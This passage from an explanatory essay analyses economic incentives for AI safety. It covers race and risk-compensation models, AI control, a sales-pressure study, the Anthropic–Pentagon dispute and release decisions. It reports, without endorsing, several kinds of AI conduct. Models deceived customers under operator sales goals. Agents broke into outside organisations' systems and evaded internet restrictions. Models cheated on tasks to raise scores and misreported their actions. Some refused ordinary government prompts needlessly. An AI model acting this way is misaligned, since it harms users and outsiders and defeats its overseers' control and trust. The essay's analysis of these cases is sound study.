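With the standard at 0.38, the generalist saves barely more than it loses in revenue (its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.19), but that small gain is enough to cut final safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak standard will reduce final safety when only the specialist has to meet it. They also let the companies bargain over the split. With a standard of 0.49, the generalist then takes 88% of the revenue and does half of the safety work, and the product's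 final safety is still 0.49.

Everyone does better in the last row of the table. The two companies could have agreed to it without a regulator, but the specialist would be tempted to cheat. Once the generalist has reached 0.5, the specialist can stop at 0.75 and make 0.31 instead of 0.25, which leaves the generalist with 0.125. The rule makes the agreement binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation, though a company can also have more selfish reasons for wanting rules that its rivals must follow.

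Weak standards don't cause this damage in Tsoy's model because the agencies fill any gap the provider leaves, even without a rule. The provider therefore gains nothing from a rule requiring them to fill it. In Laufer's model, the specialist adds the same 0.25 however little the generalist has done, so only a rule can make the specialist do the generalist's share.

Which model fits better depends on how easily a customer can fix what a provider neglects. A travel agency can write more examples about cancelled bookings, but it would struggle much more to stop an agent from sabotaging code, and might never notice the problem.

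### Making a system safer and using it more dangerously

Neither model includes the possibility that a company will respond to better safety methods by releasing a more dangerous system. An appendix to Tsoy's paper describes a mild version of this problem, in which safer chatbots lower the agencies' costs, so the agencies sell more. If training can't prevent some kinds of accident, higher sales bring more of them.

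Risk compensation means taking more risk because a technology has become safer. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no compensation in other settings, but Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010) found strong evidence of it in NASCAR racing. Racing drivers may have more reason to compensate because going slightly faster can win them a race, whereas it only gets a commuter to work a minute earlier.

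A small model shows how this could work for AI. People outside a company do an amount S of safety work. The company then chooses x, which combines how capable its system is with how widely it deploys it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−x/S), so it falls as x rises and improves with more safety work. If all goes well, the company gets a benefit of x + k. If there is a catastrophe it gets zero, so k is how much better it considers life without the system than life after the catastrophe. Its expected benefit is

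exp(−x/S) × (x + k)

This is highest when x = S − k, or when x = 0 if S is smaller than k. Once the company starts deploying the system, each extra unit of safety work leads it to add a unit of capability. Safety work lowers the risk of each unit of capability, so doubling S lets the company double x at the same risk.

The table shows what happens when S rises from 2 to 8. The percentages are chances of avoiding catastrophe. They illustrate the logic and are not forecasts.

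| Case | x before | x after | Chance before | Chance after | Chance after if x had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial offset: k = 1, x cannot exceed 3 | 1 | 3 | 61% | 69% | 88% |
| Full offset: k = 0, no limit on x | 2 | 8 | 37% | 37% | 78% |
| More than full offset: k = 1, no limit on x | 1 | 7 | 61% | 42% | 88% |

Full offset requires the company to consider life without its system as bad as the catastrophe, which is a strange belief. More than full offset requires only the ordinary view that life without the system is better than a catastrophe, and large remaining gains from raising x. In the partial case, the company would not want to raise x above 3 even if there were no danger, perhaps because the extra capability would cost more than customers would pay for it. Once x reaches 3, further safety work reduces the risk without leading the company to raise x again.

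Aviation probably went through the more-than-full case. If planes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be few crashes. Early safety improvements attracted passengers, and some of them died. Later improvements made each flight safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. The partial case in the table follows the same pattern over a wider range. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 100% while S is too low for the company to deploy anything, falls to 47% when S is 4, and climbs back to 90% when S reaches about 30.

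The company may still benefit from taking a higher risk. In the more-than-full case, its expected benefit rises from 1.2 to 3.3 because it gains much more if it succeeds. People who would suffer in a catastrophe but don't share those gains only face more risk. A regulator who held x at 1 would achieve the full improvement to 88%, but would forgo whatever good the more capable system would have done.

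Overestimating the effectiveness of safety work increases the risk of catastrophe. If a company with k = 0 believes its safety work is twice as effective as it is, it chooses x = 2S, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 37% to 14%. Tests that look only at chat and miss bad behaviour in agents could easily cause this mistake. Safety work that corrects it, such as a realistic test of a dangerous ability, may make the company more careful.

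This argument differs from Nielsen's claim that alignment work attracts funding for more powerful AI, because it applies even to systems a company could already build. It is closer to the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues describe, where a safety improvement leads to a harmful release.

### Whether developers are holding back enough

Risk compensation is plausibly weak when safety worries barely restrain developers and stronger when they restrain them a lot. A company already doing nearly everything it would do in a perfectly safe world would change little if safety improved. But a modest improvement could lead a company to release a system that it had held back for fear of a disaster and that could earn a fortune.

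Some people think that strong restraint may never arrive, and that companies will press ahead as fast as they can until they succeed or fail disastrously. In that case, safety work would be straightforwardly good. They add that much safety research helps companies agree on how large the risks are, which matters because the company that presses ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates them.

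The delays of 2026 suggest that the condition now holds for some systems, but it requires that a company give up a lot by holding a model back. A company that pauses for a few weeks loses a few weeks of progress and sales, which is little compared with what it expects to earn from the model over its life. The condition is more clearly met when a company withholds a model because nobody can keep it from going beyond its instructions, especially if the model is much more capable than those on sale. Training that fixed this problem would probably lead to the model's release, and the public would then face whatever danger remained.

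The condition probably doesn't hold for the chatbots that most people use. Companies already offer them to almost anyone, and making them a little safer would not bring a much more dangerous product to market. The same improvement in training might therefore keep nearly all of its benefit in a customer-service bot but lose most of it to riskier releases among the most capable agents. This is a judgement based on the model's logic, since nobody has measured the size of the effect in AI. Measuring it would be difficult because companies may take months or years to respond to a safety improvement.

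### More rivals, and what they know

AI companies race each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

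A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are N teams and none of them knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that gives up a tiny amount of safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. On the other side, it had a 1/N chance of winning anyway and would now win with a less safe AI. The two sides balance when

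s = µ/(eN)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity rises and as more teams join. The next table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information increases the danger because teams can use it to work out when taking risks will help them win. A team that learns it is weak can win only by cutting corners on safety. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader bases its safety level on its lead over the runner-up, and with e at 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of only 0.3. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* presents a related model with a similar result, in which safety tends to be higher when one developer has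 an overwhelming advantage and lower when rivals are evenly matched. AI companies publish test scores and can try each other's products, so the last column probably fits their situation best.

More rivals usually mean more danger, but extra teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take big risks in this situation, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

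In the race model, a team that takes full safety precautions loses one point from its score. If a better training method halved that loss, the effect would be the same as doubling µ, and Armstrong and colleagues found that a higher µ reduces the danger in every case. With five teams that have no information about capabilities, raising µ from 2 to 4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

In the model, safety only slows a team down. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *ai arms race*, objected that developers may need some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. InstructGPT showed that this is true of chatbots for customers, and to that extent the model is too pessimistic. The model also describes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release a new model every few months and can learn from accidents if the early ones are small.

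### Why the models disagree

The models differ mainly in what a company can do with the slack when safety becomes cheaper.

| Model | Effect of cheaper safety | Assumption that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | Accidents become rarer | Agencies choose how much safety to buy, but not how dangerous a product to build |
| Laufer and colleagues | Safety rises, unless a weak rule lets the generalist stop contributing | Customers pay in proportion to safety |
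| Risk compensation | Risk falls, stays the same or rises | The company can seek a larger benefit by taking more risk |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Risk falls | The prize is fixed, and safety costs speed |

If Tsoy's travel agencies could replace their chatbots with agents that spend customers' money, some would do so as soon as the agents seemed safe enough, and total losses from accidents might rise. If the teams in the race could win a larger prize by building a more dangerous AI, cheaper safety might no longer protect them. By contrast, if extra capability stops being worth having beyond some point, risk compensation becomes a temporary problem.

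This disagreement depends less on the number of rivals than on how safety affects each one's success. Competition raises safety spending among Tsoy's agencies because each agency pays for its own accidents and safety attracts customers. In the race, competition lowers safety because prioritizing it means losing. A company that sells chatbots while racing to build more powerful systems is in both situations, and could reasonably spend heavily on one kind of safety while neglecting the other.

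In all of these models, the company cares about harm to outsiders only to the extent that it suffers too. In the race model, a disaster is the worst outcome for the team that causes it, yet teams still risk one. A company that expected to survive the disaster would take more risk.

### Whether companies buy the safety that works best

The models also assume that companies get as much safety as they can for the money they spend on it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* questions this. In the simple picture, a developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety. Safety researchers can then help either by inventing techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness or by persuading the developer to give up more usefulness.

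Redwood Research thinks this picture fits a reasonable developer in a hurry, one that agrees with the safety researchers about the risks but doesn't trust a competitor that is a year behind. Such a developer picks the measures that reduce risk most for the time they take. The picture can also fit a less sympathetic company if its safety-minded employees have enough power, perhaps because they could quit, to bargain for the changes they think most useful.

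It fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The company then buys whatever satisfies them. Suppose two techniques cost the same. One cuts the chance of an accident by three percentage points, while the other cuts it by one point but is easy for an outside assessor to check. A company that has to satisfy the assessor may choose the second, and halving the price of the first might not change that choice.

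Redwood Research doubts that governments could avoid this by limiting the total risk a company may impose and letting it find the cheapest way to comply, because it doesn't expect them to enforce such a limit accurately. It expects companies to run a risk of AI takeover of something like 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that believed those figures would do something much more drastic than set a threshold. So if companies are judged to be within the limit, someone has probably underestimated the risk. Readers who find those percentages far too high have less reason to accept this part of the argument.

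The post relies on reasoning rather than measurements, but OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o in 2025 fits that reasoning fairly well, because the company acted fastest on the flattery that users were publicly mocking. Cheaper training would not have changed the company's response much, because a less flattering version of the model already existed.

Redwood Research concludes that safety researchers should also consider how easily outsiders can understand and verify a technique, and how well it works when a company isn't trying very hard. This is one reason Redwood has favoured AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model so that it can do little damage even if its training has failed. Outsiders can test such restrictions by attacking them, which is much easier than checking whether a model has good intentions.

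## What paying customers ask of a safety-trained model

Many people use a language model through a business that has built a service on it, such as a shop with an automated sales assistant. This business, the operator, pays the developer, so its wishes affect the developer's revenue more directly than the user's do. The travel agencies in Tsoy's market model want a safer chatbot because they bear the cost of its mistakes. A shop that earns more by selling a customer the wrong product doesn't have this incentive unless the customer finds out.

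### How a sales goal reaches the model

An operator controls a model mainly through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually can't see. Most of these instructions are harmless, such as a bank telling the model to discuss only banking. Developers train models to follow such instructions because few businesses would build a product on a model that ignored them.

A system prompt can also contain a sales target. Suppose a shop lists five products with its profit on each and tells the model to maximise revenue. A customer with a medical condition asks which one to buy, and the honest answer is to buy the cheapest or none of them. The instructions and the question reach the network as one sequence of tokens, and no separate component decides between them. The model's answer depends on how it was trained to weigh an operator's instructions against a user's interests.

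Fine-tuning by customers can also weaken a model's safety training. Writing a system prompt is easier, since it requires no training and any business with an account can do it.

### Eight models under sales pressure

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, tested how models handle this conflict. Both work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. They used 32 base scenarios, with eight in general retail, seven each in healthcare and travel, and five each in finance and law. In every scenario, the highest-margin products could harm the customer most, and the system prompt stated the margins.

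Each scenario had five versions. The baseline had no sales goal. The model's goal was to help customers find suitable products in the second version, to favour products that met sales targets in the third, and to maximise revenue in the fourth. In the fifth, revenue was the only measure of success, and the model was told to leave out any warning that might put a buyer off.

As the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer and adapted each message to the model's previous answer. Claude Opus 4.5 judged each conversation, scoring from 1 to 10 how far the model had served the sales goal at the user's expense. Petrova and Burden call a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure, meaning that the model actively harmed or deceived the user. The table shows the rates they report for the strongest pressure.

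| Model | Catastrophic failures | Worst field |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | none |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | Finance, 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | Healthcare, 31% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | Healthcare, 40% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% | Healthcare, 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | Healthcare, 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | Travel, 42% |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% | Healthcare, 54% |

With no sales goal, the models were almost always safe, averaging a score of 1.08. Under the strongest pressure, the average rose by 504%, to about 6.5. In the roughly 500 conversations that scored 5 or more, the most common fault was making things up, such as claiming that a product had passed clinical tests (124 cases). In 37 cases, the model steered the user away from medical advice. In five, it wrote in its reasoning that it should refuse, then went ahead.

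Each scenario also had a rating from 1 to 5 for the severity of the harm that could follow. None of the eight models clearly held back when the potential harm was more severe. A sensible salesperson might, by pushing an overpriced gadget but not something that could kill the buyer. In five models, scores for harmful behaviour rose with severity (correlations of 0.17 to 0.48). The other three showed no clear relationship, though one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, had little bad behaviour to reduce.

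### What the percentages count

These failure rates probably also include conversations at weaker levels of pressure. With 32 scenarios, each model should have had 32 conversations at the strongest level. One failure would then give a rate of about 3%, so GPT-5.2 could not have scored 2%.

The rates fit better if they combine all five levels, or 160 conversations per model, because three failures would then be 2%. Petrova and Burden also mention more than 350 catastrophic conversations. If the table covered only 32 conversations per model, it would account for about 56 of these, and nearly 300 would have to come from weaker pressure, where failures should be rarer. The average score of 6.5 is also a problem, because fewer than a quarter of the conversations in the table score 7 or more. Nearly all the rest would need to score 6, including those with Claude Opus 4.5.

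However, combining the levels doesn't explain all the figures. Each model would then have 25 finance conversations, so a single failure would be 4%, yet GPT-5.2's failure rate is 3%. The total would also be about 280 catastrophic conversations instead of 350. The number of conversations behind each percentage is therefore unclear.

If the table does combine all levels, it understates how often the weaker models failed under the strongest pressure, because it includes the baseline, where there were almost no failures. The zero for Claude Opus 4.5 is also uncertain, because that model probably faced the strongest pressure only 32 times, and a model with no failures in 32 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

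Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and the best performer, so it may have favoured itself. To check this, Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also score 450 conversations from related scenarios. All three judges rated Claude models safer than the others, by 0.34 to 0.39 points. Human scores for 100 conversations also agreed well with the judge's, with a correlation of 0.84. Favouritism by the judge is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking. But the main results imply a much larger gap, so the conversations in this check were probably milder. The auditor was also a Claude model, and it may have been worse at finding another Claude model's weaknesses.

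The severity finding is less secure than the ranking. The judge scored harm, so it may have given a lie about medicine a higher score than an equally dishonest one about a mattress. Scores would then rise with severity even if the models behaved the same way throughout.

The scenarios are simulated, and few real shops would write down that revenue is all that matters. The pressure levels are also loosely defined. In one published example from the middle level, the system prompt already makes revenue the model's only objective. In another, from the baseline level, a model received the worst possible score even though its instructions put customer safety first. The auditor's persistence probably caused some of the failures that the study attributes to sales pressure. But these problems affect the exact rates much more than the wide gap between the two safest models and the other six.

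### A result that supports both sides

Optimists can point to Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial product that received the same kinds of instructions as the other models and never failed badly. GPT-5.2 did almost as well, so the success wasn't limited to one company. Petrova and Burden think Anthropic probably trained its model on conflicts between operators and users, but this is a guess because they compared finished models, not training methods.

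Pessimists can point to the other six released models, which would deceive a customer when a business asked them to. Some came from very large companies with plenty of money for safety training. If resistance to sales pressure were clearly profitable, more developers might have trained for it already. They might also have overlooked the problem, because most safety tests use openly harmful requests from users, not instructions from a business.

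Whether these companies now copy the two safest models depends partly on what operators want. A shop that relies on repeat customers should prefer a model that won't lie for it, but a less scrupulous shop might not. Suppose misleading a customer earns the less scrupulous shop an extra $30, and one such sale in a thousand leads to a dispute costing $20,000. The expected cost is $20 a sale, so the shop makes $10 more per sale with a model that will mislead customers. If one sale in 500 leads to a dispute, the expected cost rises to $40, and the shop is better off buying a model that refuses.

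Resistance can therefore raise revenue (R in the release rule) from one operator and lower it from another. As with other hidden failures, operators will probably care least about harm that customers rarely trace back to the chatbot, such as damage from a bad supplement months later.

### Whether buyers reward the safer model

Petrova and Burden collected no data on prices or sales, so their study can't show whether the two safest models won customers. A good test would follow businesses that use several models and see whether they moved work to the safer ones after results like these were published. It would have to account for price and ability, because a company that chooses Claude for programming may never have considered how it sells supplements. Market share data can't separate safety from these other reasons for choosing a model. Developers often say their customers value safety, but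 these statements are also advertising.

Surveys would help only a little, because a manager who says safety matters may still buy the cheaper model. A convincing study would need to observe what businesses paid or which contracts they cancelled. Consumer data is a poor substitute, given how many subscribers wanted GPT-4o back. Without evidence from businesses, nobody can say with much confidence whether operators as a group pay more for resistance, pay less for it or hardly notice it.

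In 2026, one very large customer objected mainly to the developer's terms of use and only secondarily to the model's training.

### The Pentagon asks for all lawful uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a relationship that went well at first. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the department did not treat these limits as a security risk.

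In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued partly that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, Anthropic worried that AI makes things possible that lawmakers had not anticipated, so a promise to act lawfully would not limit much.

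The department argued that it should be free to use technology it has bought for any lawful purpose, and that a private supplier shouldn't decide how the military operates. This argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company, and a commander can't easily plan around a tool whose maker may object to the mission. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

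On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, none of whom had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

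Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Formal designations followed in early March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about new contract wording and said they were "very close".

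A supplier that refuses the Department of War's terms could lose sales to other customers as well as the contract. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic gave a court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic made this estimate in a request for emergency relief, so it had reason to make it high. The judges denied the request in April. They described the risk as financial harm to a single company and weighed it against the military's need for AI during an active conflict.

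### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the law in question concerned sabotage by an "adversary", which Anthropic was not. The government had also not given the company a chance to respond. Lin thought Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the department's misunderstanding of how its technology works, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

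In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind that designation covers risks from "any person", so the department did not have to show hostile intent.

The two courts also disagreed about the department's motive. The majority in Washington noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department kept giving it work, and that the department acted only when the company rejected the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, didn't consider the motive because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion.

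If the Washington majority is right, a customer left because of a safety limit, but if Lin is right, the government was mainly punishing a critic, and the case is much weaker evidence about buyers' demand for safety. Both explanations can be partly true, since the quarrel began over the limits and became more hostile as it went on.

### Contract limits and trained behaviour

Lin's order describes three layers of protection in Claude. The first is training. The second is a set of live safeguards that can detect harmful use and sometimes stop it. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, these safeguards only record risk scores that Anthropic can't see. The third is the usage policy, which for military work is "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic can't enforce it technically and can't see what the department asks Claude to do.

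The argument over surveillance and autonomous weapons was about the third layer. Accepting the Pentagon's term would not have changed the model's parameters, and keeping the limits did not physically prevent anyone from breaking them. A developer's contract could therefore forbid uses that its model would carry out, or allow uses that its model would refuse.

The appeals court's majority noted that Anthropic says it builds restrictions into Claude. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the judges found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered itself entitled to. They had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. Anthropic can't alter a model after delivering it, but this made no difference to the ruling because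 training alone could limit what the military could do with the model.

This is a problem for the optimistic view. In the sales experiment, the safest model refused to follow some of its operator's instructions. A buyer that expects to give the instructions may see such refusals as a defect, and in this case a court accepted that they could be a security risk.

There is little evidence that Claude's trained behaviour caused the government much trouble. Anthropic said that, apart from the negotiations, its government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance. The main incident in the government's briefs is from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission. The agency's complaint was about the alignment tax: it wanted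 fewer needless refusals, and it could get them without changing supplier.

### What the refusal cost

The Department of Defense had given itself six months to remove Claude. On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was still moving its classified work off Claude. If a customer with this much money and determination needs more than six months to leave, others may not switch to a model that is only modestly safer or less safe.

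The suppliers replacing Anthropic may also restrict how their models are used. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. This is OpenAI's own account, and Amodei had dismissed the safeguards in the original deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he runs a competitor.

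If OpenAI's description is accurate, the department accepted roughly the same limits from OpenAI that it had punished another supplier for requesting. The wording might explain the different treatment, especially if OpenAI's contracts let the department judge what counts as surveillance or as directing a weapon. Personal hostility might also explain it, as Lin's findings suggest. Either way, the dispute doesn't prove that the Pentagon will reject every company that sets such limits.

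In November Michael was still blaming Anthropic's terms of service. In a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that they ruled out developing weapons and managing battles, a broader description of the limits than the one in Lin's order. Anthropic had gone public the day before the interview at a value of almost $2 trillion, so the refusal had not ruined it. But investors were buying the whole company, so we can't tell from the share price whether its limits had attracted other customers or driven them away.

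In October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

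For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban, so other agencies can use Claude, and so can contractors in their other business. A complete victory for Anthropic would end the exclusion, but the Pentagon could still buy from someone else. A developer deciding whether to keep a similar limit would have to consider the possible loss of those sales.

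## What companies did when safety results conflicted with release plans

Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business because it kept two limits on military use. More often, safety conflicts with sales inside a company, when a launch date is close and a test result is bad or still missing. OpenAI and Anthropic faced this several times in 2025 and 2026. Sometimes they tested less or loosened their rules, and sometimes they held a model back. Their decisions depended on the test results, whether more training could fix the fault, how much a delay would cost, and what rivals were doing.

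### Two launches in early 2025

In February 2025, Anthropic was about to launch Claude 3.7 Sonnet when members of its safety team warned Dario Amodei that people might use it to make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Amodei told the team to take the time it needed for testing. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

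Amodei called the delay painful, but it was short and the company got the answer it wanted. The problem was that Anthropic lacked information, so nobody had to retrain the model. If the model had been able to give significant help to a would-be weapon-maker with basic technical knowledge, Anthropic's own rules would have required stronger safeguards. Until those safeguards were ready, the company would have had to weaken the model or postpone the launch.

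In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers of GPT-4 had six months. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI hoped to release the following week, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

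Suppose testers take two months on average to find such an ability, and are equally likely to find it on any given day. They would then find about 95% of these abilities in six months, and about 11% in one week. With shorter testing, the model is just as dangerous, but the company knows less about p, the chance of an accident in the release rule, and can't count undiscovered dangers against a launch.

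OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and its head of safety systems at the time said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated tests help, but mainly with dangers that someone has already thought to test for. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had relatively little time with o3 but still found that it sometimes cheated on tasks to raise its score. OpenAI released the model despite this finding, a few days after its reply.

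### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Both companies have a frontier safety policy, which sets out the safety results they require before training or releasing a powerful model. OpenAI revised its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in the same month as the newspaper report. A new clause allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger is real, announce the change, and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

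That last condition prevents the simplest kind of race to the bottom. If two companies must each stay safer than the other, neither can be the first to weaken its safeguards. But a third company with no such rule could release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and both could then weaken theirs. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause so far.

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't keep its models safe, whatever its rivals did. It dropped this promise in February 2026, the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Anthropic will now keep the original commitments only if it has a substantial lead.

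Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer that the company had hoped its pledge would lead to a treaty or a law, but none had come. He argued that Anthropic needs frontier models for its safety research, and that if it stopped training them while others went ahead, nobody would listen to its warnings. Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate such policies, gave a different reason: he thought the pledge pressured the company to understate what its models could do, since finding a dangerous ability might mean stopping work. He also thought the goals were too ambitious to be useful, and compared the company to a runner who gets a slower time by chasing the world record instead of a personal best.

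Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, agrees that if OpenAI is willing to release something dangerous, Anthropic doesn't make things much worse by releasing its own version. But he objects to Anthropic writing that it "cannot" make certain promises alone when it means it will not, and he concludes that voluntary commitments don't work. A harsher post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, points out that Anthropic made the pledge when it was worth about $4 billion, and has since replaced the one line that could stop a release with goals it grades itself on. The dates fit the charge that Anthropic gave up the promise once it became expensive, but they fit Kaplan's account equally well, because the hoped-for laws failed to arrive over the same period.

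Karnofsky's point about pressure is the company's most persuasive reason, but it supports having outsiders assess the models at least as well as it supports dropping the pledge. A softer rule removes the temptation to understate a danger mostly by making the danger carry less weight in the company's decisions.

The benefit of withholding a model depends on the kind of harm. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can go to the company with the weakest safeguards, so one careful company may prevent few attacks. But if Anthropic shuts down an agent that breaks out of its test environment, OpenAI's agents don't commit the same break-ins instead. Competitors' behavior is therefore a much weaker reason to risk accidents like these, which were the kind that made the news in the summer of 2026.

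### Break-ins during testing

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and said on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. It also reports that Meta disclosed a similar break-in in August and Google disclosed three in September. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI's agents had also got into Australia's public health insurance system, and that the company had found more than 50 cases of agents posting images from ChatGPT users to photo-sharing sites.

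The release rule treats an accident as something that follows a release, but most of these agents were still in testing or training, which shows that a company can harm outsiders with a model it never sells. The incidents also changed later decisions. They gave companies reason to think that an agent that exceeds its instructions is more likely to cause an accident than they had assumed, and ensured that journalists, prosecutors and legislators would notice the next incident.

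In late September OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. A week later OpenAI announced a decision about another model, which it described as a separate case.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October 2026, but on 28 September it said that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it described its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

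The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the fuller account that Jain gave the Wall Street Journal. Jain said GPT-6.1 had become worse in two ways than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it would proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better in other respects. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had improved at complex tasks and was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is finished. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles.

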